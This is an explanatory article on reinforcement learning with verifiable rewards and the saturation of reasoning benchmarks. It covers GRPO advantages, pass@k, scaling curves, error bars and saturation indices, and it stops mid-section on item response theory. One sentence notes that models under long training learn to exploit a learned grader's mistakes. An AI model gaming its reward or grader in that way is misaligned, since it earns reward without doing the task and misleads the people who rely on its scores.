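# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and whether reasoning benchmarks can be made harder fast enough

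## How training on checkable answers works and why it uses up fixed tests

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming. Since late 2024 it has raised scores on reasoning tests very quickly. Most of these tests are fixed lists of questions, so once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly (saturation), the scores no longer show which model is better, and somebody has to write a harder test. People may not be able to keep doing this as fast as models improve, and the harder tests may not measure what the old ones did.

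### Benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. HumanEval, a small, well-known benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 164 programming problems written by hand (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). Each problem gives the model the name of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the code, and a program called the verifier runs it on test inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Each problem has an average of 7.7 of these unit tests. In mathematics the verifier can be simpler, because it only has to pick out the final answer and compare it with a stored one. AIME, an American competition for high-school students, suits this method well because every answer is a whole number. Much of the research on RLVR uses its 30 problems from 2024.

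Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. One complete attempt is a rollout. The chance that a single rollout is correct, averaged over the problems of a benchmark, is pass@1; the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct is pass@k. To estimate pass@1, evaluators can simply repeat the test and take the share of correct answers. Pass@k needs more care. Chen and colleagues drew $n$ rollouts per problem (200 in their case), counted the number $c$ that passed, and computed

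$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ rollouts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. The simpler formula $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, where $\hat p$ is the measured pass rate, gives estimates that are too low on average.

OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The difference comes from problems that the model solves only occasionally. Chen and colleagues give single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three sample problems. Even at a rate of 0.005, a hundred attempts have about a 39% chance of at least one success, and training can use such rare successes.

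### From checked attempts to a better model

RLVR trains a model with the same apparatus. The model produces a group of rollouts for one problem, say 16, and the verifier marks each as right or wrong. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the correct rollouts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. The updated model then attempts the next batch of problems. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 problems per step, with 16 rollouts each, for 10,400 steps. Its model had to put mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as a box, where a rule could find them. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases checked the answers. The verifier checked only the result, and nobody showed the model how to reason. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade these tasks, because in long training runs a model learns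 to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

The size of each adjustment comes from a formula. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced a year earlier. It compares every rollout with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then its advantage is

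$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. A correct rollout gets $(1-0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and a wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The four positive pushes and the twelve negative ones add up to zero.

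GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every word in it, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck is reinforced as strongly as a sound derivation. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, GRPO caps how far one update can move the probabilities, and most versions also penalize drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

The same arithmetic for other groups of 16 shows where the learning comes from.

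| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Variance of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.059 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.188 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.250 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all 16 rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, even though it took as much computing as any other. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test of this, in which training used only 190 competition problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 rollouts. The advantage signal vanished, and only the penalty for drifting still affected the model.

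The number of such useless groups grows during an ordinary run because the model gets better. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University found that the share of fully solved problems rose throughout training. They kept sampling and discarded every group that was all correct or all wrong, until the batch was full of mixed groups. They added this step after a series of other improvements, and it raised their model's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%.

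For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is zero at both ends and largest at $p = 0.5$. This matters because GRPO learns from contrasts between right and wrong rollouts, and two rollouts drawn at random differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to make this exact in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the starting model with the best model attainable under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, and state that the distance between the two is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$. This is wrong as a strict bound (with $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the distance is 0.120 and the supposed minimum is 0.125), but it holds as an approximation when the penalty is strong. Their experiments still support training only on problems of middling difficulty, which beat ordinary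 GRPO with fewer than half the updates. Their headline gain of ten points on AIME amounts to only three problems on a 30-problem test.

The sharpness of the peak depends on the algorithm. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the strength of the signal from $p(1-p)$ to its square root. The signal is still strongest at $p = 0.5$, but a problem that the model solves nine times in ten now gives 60% of the peak signal instead of 36%. GRPO still cannot learn from a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail. A group of $n$ rollouts is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, with probability $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$. *DRIFT* (2026) gives the figure for eight rollouts, which is at least 83.2% whenever $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. At $p = 0.99$, even 16 rollouts produce a mixed group only about 15% of the time.

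### How the method came together

The parts of RLVR appeared within about a year. In February 2024 Shao and colleagues published GRPO, with 64 rollouts per question, but their rewards still came from a learned judge, so this was not yet RLVR. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews the field each year, dates the start of the "reasoning" wave to OpenAI's release of o1 that September. OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training. In November the Allen Institute for AI named the method in *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced the learned judge with a function that gave a reward of 10 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise, but used an older algorithm than GRPO. DeepSeek combined GRPO with rule-based verifiers in January 2025 and published the recipe. It trained R1-Zero this way, with no human-written solutions between the base model and the reinforcement learning, and the model's score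 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. By December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison quoted, was calling RLVR the de facto new major stage of model training.

### Why the tests wear out

Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei offers a rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Benchmark makers also look for tasks that are easy to verify, because they want many problems with undisputed answers that a program can grade quickly and consistently. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, similarly explains the "verifiable" in RLVR as meaning that a deterministic procedure can assign correctness labels. So what makes a task easy to grade in a test also makes it easy to train on.

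*Tulu 3* shows how close training on checkable answers can come to training for a particular test. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, each come with a separate set of training questions, and the institute trained on those. It computed the reward for MATH with the answer-checking logic from its own MATH evaluation, and it put the same worked examples before the training problems as before the test problems. This is legitimate, since publishers provide training questions for that purpose. Scores rose mainly on the kinds of problems the verifiers checked. In the 8-billion-parameter model, GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over all benchmarks moved from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model began and ended at 93.5% on GSM8K, which the institute attributed to the test being close to saturation.

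Developers can train a model for a benchmark even without the benchmark's own training questions. *DAPO* collected 17,000 competition problems and used a language model to rewrite them so that each answer was an integer, an idea taken from AIME. For example, a problem whose answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ was changed to ask for $a+b+c$. *DAPO* did this because integers are easy to parse without error, but it also meant that the model practised on thousands of problems in the answer format of AIME, the test on which the paper then reported its score. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) describes this kind of training as routine. He argues that benchmarks are verifiable environments almost by construction, and that teams at the large laboratories inevitably build training environments that closely resemble them. He offers no measurements, and there is little public evidence about what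 the laboratories train on, but the incentive he describes is clear.

By the time DeepSeek published R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, training on checkable answers had left two math tests of little use for judging whether R1 or OpenAI's o1 reasoned better. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%, a gap of less than one problem in thirty. On a 500-problem selection from MATH, R1 scored 97.3% and o1 scored 96.4%.

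A rise like this may not come entirely from better reasoning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many reported gains shrink once the models being compared get the same number of attempts and the test questions are known to be absent from the training data. Researchers still dispute whether RLVR adds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable. In either case, a test stops being useful as scores approach the maximum.

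As a model improves, its chance $p$ of solving each problem drifts towards 1. At 1, the problem teaches the model nothing and can't distinguish it from other strong models. Trainers routinely replace such problems with new ones, but a fixed benchmark keeps them. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) call this limit the "dataset ceiling" in *REASONING GYM*, and they address it with software that generates new problems at adjustable difficulty for both training and testing.

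### Adversarial scaling and what keeping pace requires

Adversarial scaling means making a test harder by finding or writing tasks that current models fail, and repeating this as the models improve. Its weakness is that it selects problems much as a trainer does when discarding solved ones, so the problems it finds may still be within reach of training. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, it will almost always fail in a single-attempt test, and the problem will look suitably hard. But in training, a group of 16 rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 about 27%. Each success gives RLVR something to reinforce. Problems just beyond a model's current ability are therefore useful for testing it and, if the developer has similar ones, for training it.

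Benchmarks keep pace with models only if people can keep finding tasks that models get wrong, that separate the best models from one another, and that are correct. A test can't separate models if they all score zero or all score 100%, just as a group of rollouts that are all wrong gives each one an advantage of zero. A correct task has a sound question and a verifier that accepts right answers. This is harder to ensure when tasks are selected because models fail them, since a good solution also counts as a failure if the answer key is wrong, and the search for hard problems will therefore collect broken ones too.

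Harder versions of a test must also measure the same ability as the original. A mathematics test can become harder through longer calculations, more obscure facts, trickier wording or deeper mathematics. Scores would fall in each case, but a model that does well on the new version would show more of the ability the original was meant to measure only if the mathematics were deeper.

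## Estimating how fast reinforcement learning raises reasoning scores

How long a new test stays useful depends on how much a model improves during training and how soon a better model replaces it. Published training runs show fairly clearly how much a single model improves. The best evidence of how quickly better models arrive is the history of scores on older tests, though reinforcement learning is only one of several causes of the changes in those scores.

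### What one training run can do

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is still a useful case because DeepSeek published the model's scores throughout training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run that raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9% lasted about 198 hours, a little over eight days, on 512 GPUs.

The score rose unevenly. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. The answers grew longer throughout the run, although DeepSeek set no target for their length.

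DeepSeek also tracked the model on MATH, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. A test of only level 5 problems would have left about 45 points of room for improvement at the start of the run and about 10 at the end.

### The shape of the curve

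Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question of whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. They held back 1,000 problems from a mathematics training set and, every 100 steps, measured the model's average pass rate on them with 16 attempts per problem. The formula they fitted for the score $R$ after an amount of computing $C$ is

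$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. In the 16,000 GPU-hour runs, $B$ was about 2 for the best recipe. With $B = 2$, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times. So 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute.

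In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve they fitted to the first half of the run predicted that the score would level off at 0.645, and it leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Their formula doesn't cover about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise too abruptly for it to fit.

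However, a plateau in one run is only weak evidence that a test will stay hard, because the ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In the same study, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, made little difference to the ceiling.

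Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Benchmark problems usually differ more from the training problems, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted curves to scores on outside benchmarks. They used scores from the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much computing in total. The curves predicted the later scores well in mathematics and less well in coding and planning.

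They also tried a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps it fitted almost as well as the S-shaped curve, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. So a good fit during the steep part of the rise can't show where the scores will flatten. Doubling the compute is also a mild test of a forecast, since OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, according to Khatri and colleagues.

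Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used a third formula on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In theirs, the failure rate falls by a constant factor each time the computing doubles:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N),$$

where $L$ is the share of problems that the model fails and $N$ is its size. The learning rate $k$ grows with size, but more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. Fits to the smaller models predicted the progress of the largest one well. The formula has no ceiling below 100%, so it is best kept for the steep part of a run.

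Tan and colleagues also found that training on the same problems up to 25 times did no visible harm compared with using fresh ones, though at 100 times the model overfitted. A developer therefore doesn't need a large supply of similar problems to train for a test. Training raised scores on mathematics tests outside the training set, but scores barely changed on programming and science, and fell for the larger models on a logic puzzle. A test that differs from the tasks developers train on should therefore stay hard for longer, at least until they start training on tasks like it.

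A bigger training budget may also let a model learn from problems it rarely solves. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of rollouts per problem grows with the budget before it levels off. Problems that look too hard for a small laboratory to train on may therefore be trainable for a large one.

All of these forecasts use a percentage score, which may be a poor choice. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two game environments and found that the average game score was hard to extrapolate. They also computed an Elo rating by comparing agents' results on the same levels, and it rose predictably as computing increased up to a hundredfold. They didn't study language models, so this is only weak evidence about forecasting reasoning scores.

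### How long ordinary tests lasted

Models scored above 90% on three older mathematics benchmarks within two to four years of their release, according to figures in Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. On Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset, some of the best models scored roughly 35% at its release in 2019 and more than 90% in 2023. GSM8K came out in 2021, and GPT-4 reached 92% on it in 2023. On MATH, also from 2021, scores rose from about 5% at release to 94.8% with o1 in 2024.

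Scores on the next group of benchmarks rose faster. The table uses DeepSeek's comparison from early 2025, which adds two tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench collects recent programming-contest problems (here from August 2024 to January 2025).

| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (December 2024) | R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 74.6% | 90.2% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
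| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.9% | 36.2% | 63.4% | 65.9% |

AIME was nearly impossible for one OpenAI model, but a model from seven months later solved four-fifths of it. New models have been coming out for nearly two years since then, so the scores in this table don't show how much room for improvement is left on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench now.

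Deveci and Ataman (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, which covers a wider set of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. At least one of the three companies had scored above 80% on 27 of them. The other 25 included 15 from 2025 and eight from 2024. Deveci and Ataman conclude that nearly all benchmarks from before 2025 had been solved, but this is an overstatement because ten of the unsolved benchmarks were from before 2025. Companies also choose which tests to report and drop those on which their models already score near the maximum.

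### Which problems go first

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, sorted the problems from the 2025 AIME, US olympiad (USAMO) and International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by difficulty. The ratings come from a scale that mathematics coaches use.

| Rating | Typical problems | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME problems 1–13 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME problems 14–15 | GPT-5 at 69% |
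| 7 | Easier olympiad problems | Public models had solved each at least once |
| 8 | Harder olympiad problems | Unreleased systems solved both at the IMO |
| 9 | Hardest olympiad problems | No model had solved one |

As in the R1-Zero run, the easy levels saturate first. At rating 6, GPT-5 solved every problem at least once in four attempts, so its pass@4 was 100%, while its pass@1 was 69%. The sample is only four problems, but such a gap is a warning to test maintainers because reinforcement learning amplifies occasional successes.

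The amplification also appears in controlled experiments. Cheng and colleagues most often found that training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. A model can therefore approach the maximum score on a test of single attempts even when training has hardly increased the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. There were exceptions where success had been rare before training, such as BoxNet, a planning puzzle on which one model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

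Epoch AI had little evidence about problems rated 9, the hardest level in its breakdown. It had two such problems and added a third from the 2024 IMO, which Google's public Deep Think model failed in all ten attempts. Ten failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% on the 2026 IMO that July. An average IMO has problems rated 9, so that level went from no solutions to full marks in about a year. The scale has only one higher level, for historically hard problems that are generally unsuitable even for very hard competitions.

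### Separating the causes

Reinforcement learning can't explain all of this. GPT-4 left little room for improvement on GSM8K more than a year before o1 appeared. On MATH, GPT-4o reached about 75% before o1, so about 70 of the 90 points gained between the first models and o1 came before the reasoning models. On AIME, almost the whole rise came with o1. That timing is consistent with reinforcement learning causing the rise, but o1 also reasons at length before answering, and OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the model. The score histories show only that the gains and the new training method came at about the same time.

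R1-Zero is much better evidence, since the model before and after the run differed only by reinforcement learning. But the size of the gain depends on the starting point. AIME scores rose 62 points from the raw pretrained model, but only 39 points from the 39.2% scored by DeepSeek-V3, the finished chat model built on the same base. Some of the 62 points probably came from skills that ordinary training after pretraining also teaches, such as following the instructions and finishing with a usable answer.

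The effect of longer reasoning is harder to separate from the effect of training, because the reasoning gets longer partly because of the training. R1-Zero learned to write more, and DeepSeek then raised its length limit. Splitting the gain between the two would require also testing the finished model under the old limit. The effect of repeated attempts is easier to isolate. When DeepSeek took the most common answer of several attempts instead of a single answer, the AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% without further training.

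Pretraining affects what reinforcement learning can achieve, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They worked with chess, where small models are cheap to train and a program can check every move. Models of up to a billion parameters learned from human games, then from worked examples, and finally from puzzles with GRPO. Shen and colleagues fitted the scores after reinforcement learning with

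$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}).$$

$L$ is the model's error in predicting human moves after pretraining, $N$ is the model's size, $T$ is the amount of pretraining data and $C$ is the reinforcement learning compute, measured against a reference level $C_{\text{ref}}$. Models with lower error after pretraining tended to score higher after reinforcement learning (the absolute rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.99). The slope $g$ was steeper for models with more pretraining data, so the same tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised their scores more.

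No single share of the gain therefore belongs to reinforcement learning, because part of it depends on pretraining and reinforcement learning together, much as a field's area depends on both its length and its width. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern across 14 stages of pretraining. Both experiments were small compared with the training of a commercial model, and the formula describes only the part of the curve before it flattens.

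Tools and the harness, the software around the model, are the hardest causes to assess from published scores. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of six IMO problems after people translated the questions into formal language. Skuse reports that three of the solutions took three days in total. In 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six in ordinary language within the competition's time limits. According to Skuse, these systems used large-scale search over thousands of lines of reasoning. The model, the form of the questions, the time allowed and the search all changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to solving one more problem. To measure the harness's effect, an evaluator has to run the same model with and without it.

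### The pace in late 2026

The most direct estimate of current speed comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which include those a program can check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, possibly because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

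METR also guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That estimate covers AI's help with research and doesn't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported from tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as well.

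A new test that would have lasted 18 months at the earlier pace would last nine at twice that pace, and between six and 14 over the range that METR considers plausible. This assumes that scores on the test rise in step with the index. A test close to what developers already train on will probably last less time, and one on which most models initially score near zero may last longer.

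## Measuring whether a benchmark still separates the best models

Percentage scores alone don't show whether a benchmark still separates the best models. Scores of 98% and 95% differ clearly on a test of 5,000 questions, while the difference between 60% and 55% on a test of 50 questions could easily be chance. The maintainer has to compare the gaps between the leading models with the gaps that chance would produce, and check whether the test leaves enough room for a better model to score higher.

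### The error in a score and in a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how different. For a model that scores $s$ on $n$ questions, with one attempt at each, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

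A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score covers the true value about 95% of the time. On AIME's 30 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of 7.3 points, so the range runs from about 66% to about 94%.

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. If the models score 98% and 95% on 500 questions, their standard errors are 0.63 and 0.97 points, and the standard error of the gap is 1.16 points. The three-point gap is therefore 2.6 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. R1 and o1 differ by 0.9 points on the 500-problem selection from MATH, which is less than the gap's standard error of about 1.1 points.

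This formula is right for models that answered different questions. When both answer the same ones, they tend to fail on the same hard questions, and those failures cancel out in the comparison. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results, the error becomes

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B}.$$

In the 500-question example, the better model failed ten questions and the other failed 25. If both models failed the same five questions, only the 25 questions that exactly one model answered correctly help show which is better. Comparing the models question by question then reduces the standard error of the gap from 1.16 to 0.99 points without adding any questions.

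Related questions make a model's benchmark score less precise. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

Repeated attempts reduce the noise from the model's own randomness. If the model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second attempt at each question removes a third of the variance of the score, but no number of attempts removes more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so ten attempts at 30 problems give a noisier score than one attempt at 300.

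### How small a gap a test can detect

A gap of 1.96 standard errors passes the usual test of significance. But if the true gap is exactly that large, a repeat of the experiment would detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection (the test's statistical power), the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors. The smallest gap that a test can reliably detect is then

$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}},$$

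where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the models' results on a question. For two models near 80% on AIME, with a correlation of 0.5 and one attempt per problem, this comes to about 20 points, or six problems out of 30.

Miller uses the same reasoning to recommend at least 1,000 questions for a new test. In the worked example, detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. However, it also assumes that the models' answers involve no randomness. For reasoning models, with one attempt per question and the same even spread of difficulty, the corrected formula gives about 3,600 questions. With ten attempts per question, it gives about 1,020, so the recommendation is still reasonable.

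Even very large tests often can't separate models with adjacent ranks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the 2.80 standard to the ten best models on a public leaderboard of open models for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models, all below 0.9 points, fell short of the standard. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number to six. At first, 432 questions seemed enough to establish the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models. But that gap came largely from a few subjects, and the requirement rose to 13,621 questions once Kotawala treated the subjects as a sample too. On four other tests, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, no gap of two points or less met the standard, while every gap above five points did.

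### The saturation index

These calculations compare two models at a time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, wanted one number that describes the whole top of a leaderboard. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, and replace the number of questions with its square root:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

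$R$ is the gap measured in standard errors. The saturation index $S$ is close to 1 when that gap is small. Saturation counts as very low when $S$ is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above that.

Suppose the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 95% on 500 questions. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, 22.4, as the sample size, so the standard error of the gap is 5.5 points, $R$ is 0.55 and the index is 0.74, which is high saturation. If the formula used all 500 questions, the standard error would be 1.16 points, $R$ would be 2.59 and the index would be about 0.001, which is very low saturation.

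Using the square root of the number of questions is a practical compromise. The benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest would have dominated the results. But there is no statistical reason to treat 500 questions as if they were 22. Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label, and when they ignored test size altogether, 23% did. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% did. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index can therefore show which of two tests is closer to exhaustion, but its labels depend too heavily on these choices to mean much.

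They also published the details for five tests. The last column below recalculates the index with the full number of questions.

| Test | Gap, first to fifth | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Published index | Index with full $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.6 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH, 500 problems | 1.0 points | 1.4 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 points | 2.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
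| TruthfulQA | 6.7 points | 4.2 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 points | 8.7 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

Using the full number doesn't fix the labels. MATH's label changes to low saturation, even though its five best models were within 1.4 standard errors of one another, too close for the test to separate. Even among five equally good models whose scores vary independently, the gap between first and fifth averages about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.07. The gap exceeds 2.7 standard errors about one time in twenty. With 2.7 as the threshold, LiveCodeBench still separated its first model from its fifth, despite its label. The example with 98% and 95% falls just short, at 2.6, and a paired comparison might settle whether those models differ.

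### What sixty benchmarks showed

Akhtar and colleagues calculated their index for 60 text benchmarks, mostly from reports that large developers published between 2022 and 2025. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, or nearly half, including 14 where it was very high. That share is only a rough figure because the labels are weak. Newer models have also come out since they collected the scores.

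Of the properties examined, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of age is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this difference on its own isn't statistically significant. Age was a clearer predictor in a regression that controlled for other properties.

The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. If the scores stay at 98% and 95% while the test grows from 500 to 5,000 questions, the index drops from 0.74 to 0.39, although the models haven't changed. The drop reflects a real advantage, because a larger test detects smaller gaps, but it isn't evidence that models take longer to reach the top of a large test.

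Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets. Even if all four had escaped high saturation, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the study could hardly have detected a protective effect. There were more data on answer formats, and the 28 benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar answers were about as saturated as the 31 with free answers. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is the study's most encouraging finding for anyone planning to write harder questions.

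### Stagnation

LiveBench had the highest index in the table, but the best models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that the leading models are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the highest possible score. On a saturated test, the leading models are also indistinguishable, but they score close to that maximum. A stagnated test may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. This happened with AIME's problems, on which GPT-4o had scored 9%, when o1 arrived.

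The index doesn't distinguish between the two, because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the limit. If five scores are close together, all of them are close to the best one, whether that is 99% or 20%. So the count of 29 includes stagnated tests. To find out which kind of test they have, maintainers need to read the questions that all the leading models fail. If the answer key is wrong for many of them, the models may already be at the noise ceiling, the highest score that correct work can earn. If the questions are sound, the models can still improve.

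### What one question contributes

Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for school and psychological tests, explains why a test loses its use as scores rise. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

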